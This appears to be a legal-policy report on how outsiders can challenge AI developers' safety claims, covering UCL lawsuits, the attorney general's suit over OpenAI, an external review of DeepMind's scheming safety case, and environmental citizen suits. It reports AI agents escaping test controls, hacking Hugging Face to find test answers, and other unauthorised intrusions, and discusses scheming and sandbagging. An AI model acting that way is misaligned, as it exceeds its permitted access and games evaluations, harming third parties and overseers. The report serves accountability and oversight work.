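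The complaint also lists recent incidents, taken from news reports, in which AI agents allegedly acted without human direction. They include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups could prove some of these incidents more easily than a forecast of catastrophe, but each caused far less harm than the injunction is meant to prevent.

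### How a private group gets standing

Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) without having lost anything. Voters ended this with Proposition 64, after some lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition", so even a well-founded fear of a future catastrophe does not qualify.

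An advocacy group must therefore identify a loss of its own. The California Supreme Court held in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that a group cannot rely on its members' losses. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the same court accepted the claims of people who said they had bought locks only because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label. The locks worked, but the buyers had lost money they would otherwise have kept.

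The nonprofits' best precedent is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The medical association, a nonprofit that represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors on how to respond. The lower courts ruled that this was not a loss of money or property. The state Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that an organisation pays for its employees' time and loses something of value when it has to divert that time from other work.

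The court set limits so that groups could not gain the right to sue simply by spending money. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the business practice must threaten that mission, and the organisation must have spent the resources responding to the threat. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

Suppose a children's charity pays an employee $40 an hour. After an AI company releases a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, she puts aside a reading project and spends 50 hours writing a warning guide for schools. The charity has diverted $2,000 worth of work and can probably sue. If she spends the same 50 hours collecting examples for the charity's lawyers, that work doesn't give the charity standing.

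The nonprofits make this kind of argument. Swenson reported that they claim to have diverted resources from planned work to address acute harms threatened by each company's models. EconoTimes mentioned a diversion by only one of them, the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The Fund's diversion alone might be enough, since courts often let a case proceed if one plaintiff has standing.

At first the groups only have to allege the diversion in enough detail, because a judge considering an early request to dismiss the case assumes the alleged facts are true. Later they will need evidence, such as budgets and time records that show what staff stopped doing, when and why.

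The companies could reply that the nonprofits are partly responding to harm that may never happen, whereas the medical association was responding to a policy Aetna had already adopted. A group founded to warn about AI may also struggle to show that it diverted resources, because it would have been warning about AI anyway. Heat Initiative or Public Citizen may find this easier because they also work on other subjects. The groups must also link their losses to the conduct they want to stop, and a guide written because of OpenAI's agents does little to show that Meta caused a loss.

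None of these replies is clearly decisive, and standing is probably not the weakest part of the case. The groups also avoided federal standing doctrine by suing in a state court. Applying that doctrine in 2024, the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private person with standing under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) can seek an injunction to protect the general public without bringing a class action. In principle, a charity that lost $2,000 could therefore ask a court to change how a company treats millions of people.

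### Could a judge order a freeze?

Even if the groups have standing, they must convince a judge to act against a harm that has not happened. The UCL allows injunctions against a business that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the groups do not have to wait for a catastrophe. But California courts generally want evidence that the harm is probable, and the groups have much better evidence for hacking than for human extinction. Hetzscholdt, a blogger who analysed the complaint in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), found the evidence of models circumventing safety controls credible but called the claims about existential threats speculative. Hetzscholdt also objected that the groups tend to assume developers cannot control a model they do not fully understand. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, but society allows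 them because people can test and monitor them.

The groups can answer that the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, and a judge might reasonably act on that risk without proof that the accident is more likely than not. If the harm is irreversible, waiting for proof also defeats the purpose of an injunction. But this argument requires a defensible estimate of the probability, and the companies' general warnings do not provide one for any particular model.

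A second difficulty is that the groups are asking a judge to make technology policy. California courts sometimes decline to hear a UCL claim that would involve them in complex regulation better suited to a legislature or an agency. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to enforce nursing-home staffing rules because it would have had to decide how to classify facilities and workers, a task that belonged to a state health department. But in *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), another appeals court let a claim over insurance for autism treatment continue because the claim depended on what a statute required. Deciding how capable AI should become looks more like the task in *Alvarado*.

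The companies can also argue that California's legislature has already considered frontier AI and, in SB 53, chose disclosure over a ban. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), a plaintiff cannot use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it. SB 53 does not expressly authorise companies to build dangerous models, and it leaves other legal remedies in place, which weakens this defence.

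The companies could also face contradictory demands. Plaintiffs in one case might argue that the companies must stop, while a separate lawsuit mentioned in Bot Mutiny accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Legislatures can settle such conflicts with a general rule, but a court usually decides only the dispute between the parties before it.

The most serious problem is the breadth of the proposed freeze. A company must be able to tell what an injunction forbids, because disobeying it can be contempt of court, but "more capable" has no agreed measure. A new model might write better software but be worse at biology, or it might refuse dangerous requests more reliably because it understands them better. The order would also bind only five groups of companies, so a rival outside the case could continue development and overtake them.

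To get a freeze before trial, the groups would need a preliminary injunction, and California courts generally require private plaintiffs who obtain one to post a bond. The bond compensates the defendant if the order turns out to have been wrong. Halting five of the world's largest AI developers for even a few months could cost them billions of dollars, more than any nonprofit could guarantee. A court can sometimes excuse plaintiffs who cannot pay, but it might hesitate to do so when so much money is at stake.

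The UCL allows a judge who finds a violation to issue whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition, including orders narrower than a complete freeze. The judge could, for example, require a company to isolate its test systems from the internet or let outside experts inspect them. Such an order would be easier to write, supervise and defend on appeal than a freeze, and it would fit the evidence about escaped agents much better.

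### What the attorney general can do that a nonprofit cannot

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court four days after the nonprofits. He also relies on the UCL and public nuisance, but his case concerns only OpenAI and centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, used an environment it should have known was flawed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state is mainly alleging that a public statement was false and that precautions were inadequate, while the nonprofits argue that no existing precaution is good enough.

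Some of the facts are undisputed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The court must still decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whether it misled the public and whether its conduct was a nuisance.

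| Under the UCL | Private group | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Must show its own loss of money or property | Yes | No |
| Can compel evidence before suing | Generally no | Yes, by investigative subpoena |
| Can obtain an injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Can obtain civil penalties | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Must usually post a bond for an order before trial | Yes | No |

The subpoena appears to have made a considerable difference. Bonta announced an investigation in September, served the subpoena on the 30th and sued 47 days later. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

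The nonprofits had no comparable evidence. They cited press reports that several companies were investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of cyberattacks and similar events. Those numbers are larger but much vaguer, and a newspaper's account of an investigation is weaker evidence than a company's own admission. Now that the nonprofits have sued, they can demand documents from the companies, but they had to decide what to allege before seeing any.

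The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, which no court has tested. The two sides may have counted differently, for example if OpenAI published only the more serious incidents. A subpoena also does not guarantee cooperation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta accused the company of stonewalling state investigations.

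Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading message to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the total was large because the company had sent out so many deceptive communications.

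An outsider with evidence against a developer may therefore do better to take it to a public prosecutor than to sue. Under the UCL, district attorneys and the city attorneys of California's largest cities can also seek penalties, so the outsider has several offices to approach, though each can decline without giving a reason.

Other states are using general law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Claims Journal reported in mid-November that the request was still pending. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want to bar it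 from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values, which would be even harder for a court to check than outside oversight.

### Could a group use the UCL to enforce SB 53?

A group that wanted to dispute one risk determination could try a much narrower UCL claim than the nonprofits' suit. It could allege that a developer broke SB 53 by ignoring its own safety framework, argue that this was an unlawful business practice, and ask the court to order the developer to follow the framework. The Midas Project could have framed its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex this way if it had also lost money or diverted staff because of the release.

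Neither November lawsuit appears to test this route. The nonprofits' and the attorney general's complaints do not cite SB 53 in their headings, and none of the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful is a breach of a safety framework. A heading does not have to name every law that a plaintiff relies on, so the attorney general could still use SB 53 as one basis for his claim that OpenAI acted unlawfully, if the act covers the Hugging Face attack.

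A developer would argue that only the attorney general may enforce SB 53. An advocacy group could reply that it is asking for an injunction, not penalties, and cite *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013). In that case, the California Supreme Court let bank customers base a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law on a federal savings law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. The court reasoned that Congress had left states free to enforce similar standards through their own laws. A judge might find that SB 53's wording shows a different intention, but the group would at least be asking the court to compare a company's conduct with a written promise, a more familiar task than deciding how capable AI should be allowed to become.

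## Can outsiders get the evidence to show that a safety claim is wrong?

Outsiders can seldom show that a developer's safety claim is false, because the records that would settle the question stay inside the company, but they can often show from published documents that the argument for it has gaps. California's attorney general can demand such records by subpoena, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. Until they have a lawsuit under way, outsiders without that power depend on what the developer publishes, how the model behaves in ordinary use, and what the developer agrees to show them.

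### What each kind of access can prove

Published figures are sometimes enough to dispute a test result. In the Larkfield example, 3 of 12 novices succeeded with the model's help and 2 of 12 without it. If the company publishes those numbers, anyone can calculate how uncertain the result is. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.3 to 7.4, so the model could cut novices' success rate to about a third or multiply it by seven, and the data would be compatible with either. Critics cannot do this calculation if Larkfield publishes only "a 50% increase".

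Outsiders need the least access to dispute whether a standard is adequate, because the evidence on how much harm society should tolerate lies mostly outside the company. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks from the published texts alone, but they found that companies make this harder than necessary. If a developer does not state how much risk it accepts, outsiders have to infer this from its choice of safeguards. They also cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment when a developer revises its framework without listing and explaining the changes.

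An outsider can refute a claim that a model is unable to do something by clearly demonstrating the ability once in ordinary use. Proving danger is much harder when the model refuses or fails, because a filter may be hiding the ability. The public product may also differ from what the company tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently after a change to its filters, tools or hidden instructions, and that companies keep other versions for internal use. A fault that a researcher finds in a chatbot in November may therefore not have existed when the developer reached its determination in August.

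Proving that a developer ignored its own framework usually takes privileged access. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was unusual because OpenAI's documents showed that it had not applied the safeguards in question. Nobody could discover from Larkfield's website or chatbot that the company had tested an earlier version of the model. Many other false statements can't be exposed from public material either. To show that the independent experts saw only the test plan, for example, a critic would need their correspondence or help from one of the experts.

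### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much a skilled team can do with published documents and very little help from the developer. It examines a 2025 argument by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way even if it had such goals.

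The argument was that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the argument continued, lacked at least one of these abilities because it did badly on tests designed to measure them. If both are necessary, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect.

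The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce; City St George's, University of London; and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Between them they knew safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case.

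The reviewers worked from DeepMind's paper, its safety framework and the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, a short public document about the model. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began, and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers saw none of the internal records, such as a hazard log, that would normally support a safety case in other industries, and they did not know whether DeepMind had any.

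Bloomfield helped to devise their method, Assurance 2.0, which is used to build and challenge safety cases. Each reviewer first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that no one would sway the others. The team then asked what decision the case was meant to support, drew its own model of the system, and worked out how such a system might cause harm. Some members checked the logic of every step while others read the cited research and assessed the test results. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it.

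DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its claim, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people rely on. It was also unclear whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory.

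The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as exploratory research. An outsider trying to contest a risk determination could therefore refute a document that no decision depended on.

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Barrett and colleagues considered this analogy intuitive but found little evidence for it, so they looked for cases where serious harm had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after flawed software sent more than four million orders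 to the market in 45 minutes.

DeepMind's premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The CrowdStrike incident is enough to refute that premise as worded, so DeepMind would have to defend a narrower one. The two examples do not show that a deliberate saboteur would have escaped detection, because both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

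The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. For example, a model without an ability might fail a test 95% of the time, while a model with the ability might still fail 60% of the time because the test is narrow. A failure would then be only 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 times as likely from the model without the ability, which is weak evidence of inability. The reviewers thought such numbers were too subjective to publish, so they gave verbal grades instead. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably succeed at DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

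They also argued that behavioural tests alone could never justify such a strong conclusion. For systems that can cause severe harm, safety engineers typically want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. A developer could fairly object that this standard would rule out every current general-purpose model, but the original argument still falls short because DeepMind had not explained what lower standard it was using or why that was acceptable.

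The reviewers also wanted DeepMind to state what observation would make its safety case invalid. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, including planning and awareness of context, but DeepMind would be working to improve both during those months because they make a model more useful.

Barrett and colleagues established the first kind of complaint, that the evidence did not support the conclusion, but DeepMind had no duty to act on it. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they praised DeepMind for making an unusually explicit argument and publishing its tests. They attributed the shortcomings to the state of the field as a whole.

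The reviewers recommend that future reviewers form their own view of the hazards, and of how rigorous the case needs to be, before they read the developer's. They also recommend searching the whole argument for reasons it might fail. The two people who formally weighed the evidence found the exercise instructive but its results not directly useful.

Developers should say which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, where it is weakest and what would invalidate it. Ideally they would let trusted reviewers run tests and inspect logs. A developer that cannot allow this should at least provide sample logs and examples of failures or near misses. If it must withhold evidence, it should say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. The reviewers also want safety cases to name the company as author instead of individual employees, partly because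 people find criticism of their own work uncomfortable.

The team would rather have several rounds of challenge and reply than a single report. Many of its main concerns emerged when members pooled their notes after the first reading. With a responsive developer, the team could have sent the case back then and asked for the missing information, which would have saved much of the four months' work.

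### What deeper verification would take

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their loose estimates, and the last column shows what they expected as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
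| AAL-2 | Also unredacted safety cases, sample logs, past incidents and staff from several departments | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | All models, relevant records and internal safety communications | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Also tamper-evident logs and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

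An auditor at the first level (AAL-1) takes most of the company's statements at face value and could easily miss it when the company doesn't follow its written policy. At the second level (AAL-2), the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model being audited is the one the public uses. That should expose a company like Larkfield, which tested one version and released another. Only the upper two levels are designed to catch a company that deliberately deceives auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach AAL-1.

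Most advocacy groups could not afford even the cheapest of these, and any group that could would still need the developer's consent. The DeepMind review was far cheaper. If a month of an expert's time costs $15,000, the four months it took would cost $60,000, a fifth of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. Four months is still a third of one employee's year, which is a serious commitment for a group with three full-time staff.

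Developers' own frameworks do little to fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. The median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. Immature science therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores, since other AI companies had already made stronger commitments.

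### Secrecy and terms of service

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Details of how a model was trained would help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's November assessment. Describing how a model might help someone make a weapon could itself help someone make one. Brundage and colleagues accept both concerns and suggest that part of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or that an AI tool could analyse material too sensitive for people to see directly.

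These arrangements suit auditors better than challengers. An advocacy group that signed a non-disclosure agreement might learn that a determination was wrong and be unable to say so. An American court can order a company to show confidential documents only to the other side's lawyers and experts, who can use them in the case. But the challenger has to bring a viable lawsuit first.

Terms of service are an obstacle even for researchers who don't need confidential information. Testing a safeguard may require trying to defeat it, and OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users to bypass its safety measures. The company can close a researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear a lawsuit under computer-crime law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing,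 and it was written with conventional security flaws in mind, so it may not cover a test of whether a model deceives its users.

### Protection for researchers and disclosure of flaws

A safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, that researchers who follow certain rules will not be punished for their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites two safe harbour proposals. In one of them, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The commitment on accounts matters because a researcher who loses access cannot finish the work, even if the developer doesn't sue.

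It is hard to decide who counts as acting in good faith, because a developer can exclude its critics if it makes the decision, and a criminal can claim to be a researcher if researchers decide for themselves. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrow protection for safety researchers and for auditors who follow established best practice. They also warn against leaving nobody liable for harm.

Longpre and colleagues made a related proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrowing from software security, where a researcher typically reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. For AI, they proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and a way to send reports to every affected company, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. This would help a challenger collect evidence, but a developer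 could fix the reported flaw without reconsidering its risk determination.

By 2026, developers had only partly adopted these ideas. The most substantial commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta declined to sign. Signatories agree to give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow set conditions. Companies may normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. However, each company decides which evaluators are suitable, using its own published criteria.

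In the United States, SB 53 protects employees who report dangers but offers outside researchers nothing comparable. Companies also pay outsiders to find some flaws. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for weaknesses in its biological safeguards was open to selected applicants, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The bounty may improve the safeguards, but it gives the public no evidence for disputing OpenAI's claims about them.

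### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Litigation can also expose the challenger's records. In August 2025 OpenAI served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode received one too, as Goldman reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI sent similar demands to The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* mentions several other small groups that had criticised the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit.

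OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had supported Musk in that case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so the company wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a standard way to gather information. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but it and The Midas Project denied taking money from him.

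Kwon published OpenAI's demands himself, so the two sides agree on much of what it requested, but they disagree about the motive. The subpoena to Calvin asked for communications about SB 53, then a bill, and its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported that OpenAI denied opposing the bill and said it had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

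The Midas Project received an even broader demand. It covered all the group's funding sources and every document about OpenAI's governance or any change to it, according to *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. He also said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk.

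OpenAI's explanation accounts well for the questions about funding but much less well for those about SB 53. Even Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". In late August, a judge had ruled that OpenAI must wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's offer to buy the company and Meta's possible role in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). That ruling did not settle whether the demands on the nonprofits were proper.

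Whatever OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas burdened small organisations. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October OpenAI had not pursued the matter. Free legal help had saved Encode thousands of dollars, possibly tens of thousands. According to Futurism, Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news of its subpoena spread. A former employee or researcher with evidence against a developer might also hesitate to share it with a group whose correspondence the developer could demand. Both groups still publicly challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

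## How do US environmental citizen suits work, and how many can be brought?

US environmental citizen suits let private people ask a federal court to enforce pollution law against a company or an agency. Plaintiffs often avoid the evidence problem that outsiders face with AI, because many polluters must report their own test results to the public. But environmental groups bring few of these suits. *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021) found about 350 federal environmental cases of all kinds a year from 2001 to 2016, with environmental groups as plaintiffs in fewer than half. Citizens filed only 170 Clean Water Act suits against private polluters in those 16 years.

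Congress created the first environmental citizen suit in the Clean Air Act of 1970. It put similar provisions in the Clean Water Act of 1972 and in most of the major environmental statutes that followed.

### From a permit limit to a court order

A citizen suit against a polluter depends on a specific legal duty. The Clean Water Act forbids a factory to discharge pollutants into a river without a permit, and the permit typically sets numerical limits. Suppose a permit limits a metal-plating plant's discharge to a monthly average of 1.0 milligram of zinc per litre. To prove a violation, a plaintiff has to show only that the plant exceeded this limit. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the limit was right, that the plant was careless or that the zinc killed any fish.

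The evidence comes from the plant's own reports. The plant must sample its wastewater and submit the results to the authorities, usually every month, in a discharge monitoring report. A manager certifies each report, and knowingly lying in one is a crime. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts much of this data online. If the plant reports 1.4 milligrams for March and 1.3 for June, a volunteer can find both violations, and courts generally treat the reports as admissions. The company can argue that its laboratory made a mistake, but judges are reluctant to accept this after the company has certified the number.

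Before suing, the group must normally send a notice of intent to the company, the EPA and the state, and then wait 60 days. The notice must identify the limit, the violations and their dates. The wait gives the company time to comply and the government time to act. The Supreme Court enforces the notice requirement strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), two dairy farmers sued over pollution from a landfill next to their land and won at trial. The Court ordered the case dismissed because they had notified the county that ran the landfill but not the state or the EPA.

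A company that fixes the problem during the 60-day notice period may escape a Clean Water Act suit. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that citizens cannot sue under that act over wholly past violations. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing or likely to recur. But in 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let citizens sue over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

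A citizen suit also cannot go ahead if the EPA or the state has already sued over the same violation and is diligently pursuing the case. This rule is called the diligent prosecution bar. Judges usually defer to the government's handling of its case, even if it settles for less than the group wanted, but they have made exceptions. When Friends of the Earth threatened to sue Laidlaw, the operator of a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina, the company asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, and Laidlaw paid the filing fee. The two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the group's case continue.

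If the group wins, the judge can order the company to comply and to pay a penalty to the US Treasury, not to the group. The maximum under the Clean Water Act is about $68,000 per violation per day. Courts have generally counted a breach of a monthly average as a violation on every day of that month, so the plating plant's two bad months would count as 61 violations (31 + 30), with a maximum penalty of about $4.2 million. Judges often set a much lower penalty after considering how serious the violations were, what the company saved by not complying and whether it tried to comply. Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 489 times, and the judge set the penalty at $405,800.

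Since the group cannot keep the penalty, its main financial protection is fee shifting, which lets the judge order the company to pay the group's lawyers and expert witnesses if the group achieves at least some success. A group that loses usually has to pay the company's lawyers only if the suit was frivolous. But the Supreme Court limited what counts as success in *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001). Under statutes that award fees to a "prevailing party," a plaintiff generally cannot recover fees if the defendant gives in before the court issues a judgment or approves a settlement, even if the plaintiff gets everything it wanted.

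### Suits against agencies

Citizens can also sue the agency that was supposed to act. If a statute requires the EPA to review an air-quality standard by a certain date and the EPA misses the deadline, a citizen can ask a judge to order the review. The judge can set a new deadline but cannot normally tell the agency what to conclude. Under related laws, outsiders can challenge a new regulation or a specific decision, such as a mining permit, by arguing that the agency broke the law, skipped a required procedure or acted without good reason.

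These suits are less useful when an agency chooses not to prosecute a polluter. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review such choices, because agencies have to decide how to use limited staff and money. That makes the right to sue the polluter directly important. SB 53 gives outsiders no comparable right, so someone who thinks California's attorney general should have acted on The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex cannot use that law to sue OpenAI instead.

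### Who has standing in federal court

Even if a statute lets "any person" sue, a federal court can hear the case only if the plaintiff has standing under the Constitution. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to remedy it. The case concerned a rule that exempted US agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife had travelled to see endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return, but had no definite plans. The Supreme Court ruled that intending to go back "some day" was not enough, and that Congress could not let people sue merely because they wanted the government to obey the law.

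In 2000, the Supreme Court's decision in *Laidlaw* made the test easier to meet for people who live near a polluter. The trial judge had found no proof that Laidlaw's mercury harmed the river. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to show harm to themselves, not to the river. It found that people had been injured if they had stopped fishing, swimming or picnicking there because they reasonably feared the pollution. The court also held that a penalty paid to the Treasury could help them by discouraging the company from polluting again.

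Later decisions made it harder for groups to prove standing by showing that some member would probably be harmed. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that let the Forest Service approve some small logging projects without public comment. The dissenting justices thought it very likely that some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members would visit an affected forest. The majority still required the groups to name a specific member whom a specific project would harm.

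*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the agency had not sent out their reports, and a risk of future harm alone did not justify damages. The court added that a person facing a substantial and imminent risk may still seek an injunction to prevent the harm. To illustrate the general rule, the court said that a Maine landowner can sue a factory that pollutes their land, but someone in Hawaii who objects to the same violation cannot.

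Most people who worry about a dangerous AI model are more like the person in Hawaii. The Supreme Court has held that a widely shared injury can still count if it is concrete, but a small increase in everyone's risk of a catastrophe may not be concrete or imminent enough. A company would have a much easier case if an AI agent had broken into its computers.

The parties can also dispute standing for individual days of violations. Environment Texas and the Sierra Club sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, relying largely on the company's own reports. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, told the trial judge to decide which of more than 16,000 days of violations the groups had standing to sue over. The judge accepted fewer than 4,000 and cut the penalty from $19.95 million to $14.25 million. The full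 appeals court left that penalty in place in December 2024.

### Vague permit conditions and *San Francisco v. EPA*

Citizen suits work best when the permit tells the polluter exactly what to do, and a Supreme Court decision in March 2025 made this more important. The EPA had given San Francisco a permit for a sewage plant that discharges into the Pacific. The permit set specific requirements, but it also forbade any discharge that contributed to a violation of water-quality standards, which describe how clean the ocean should be rather than what the plant may discharge. San Francisco objected that it could meet every specific requirement and still break the law if the water was too dirty.

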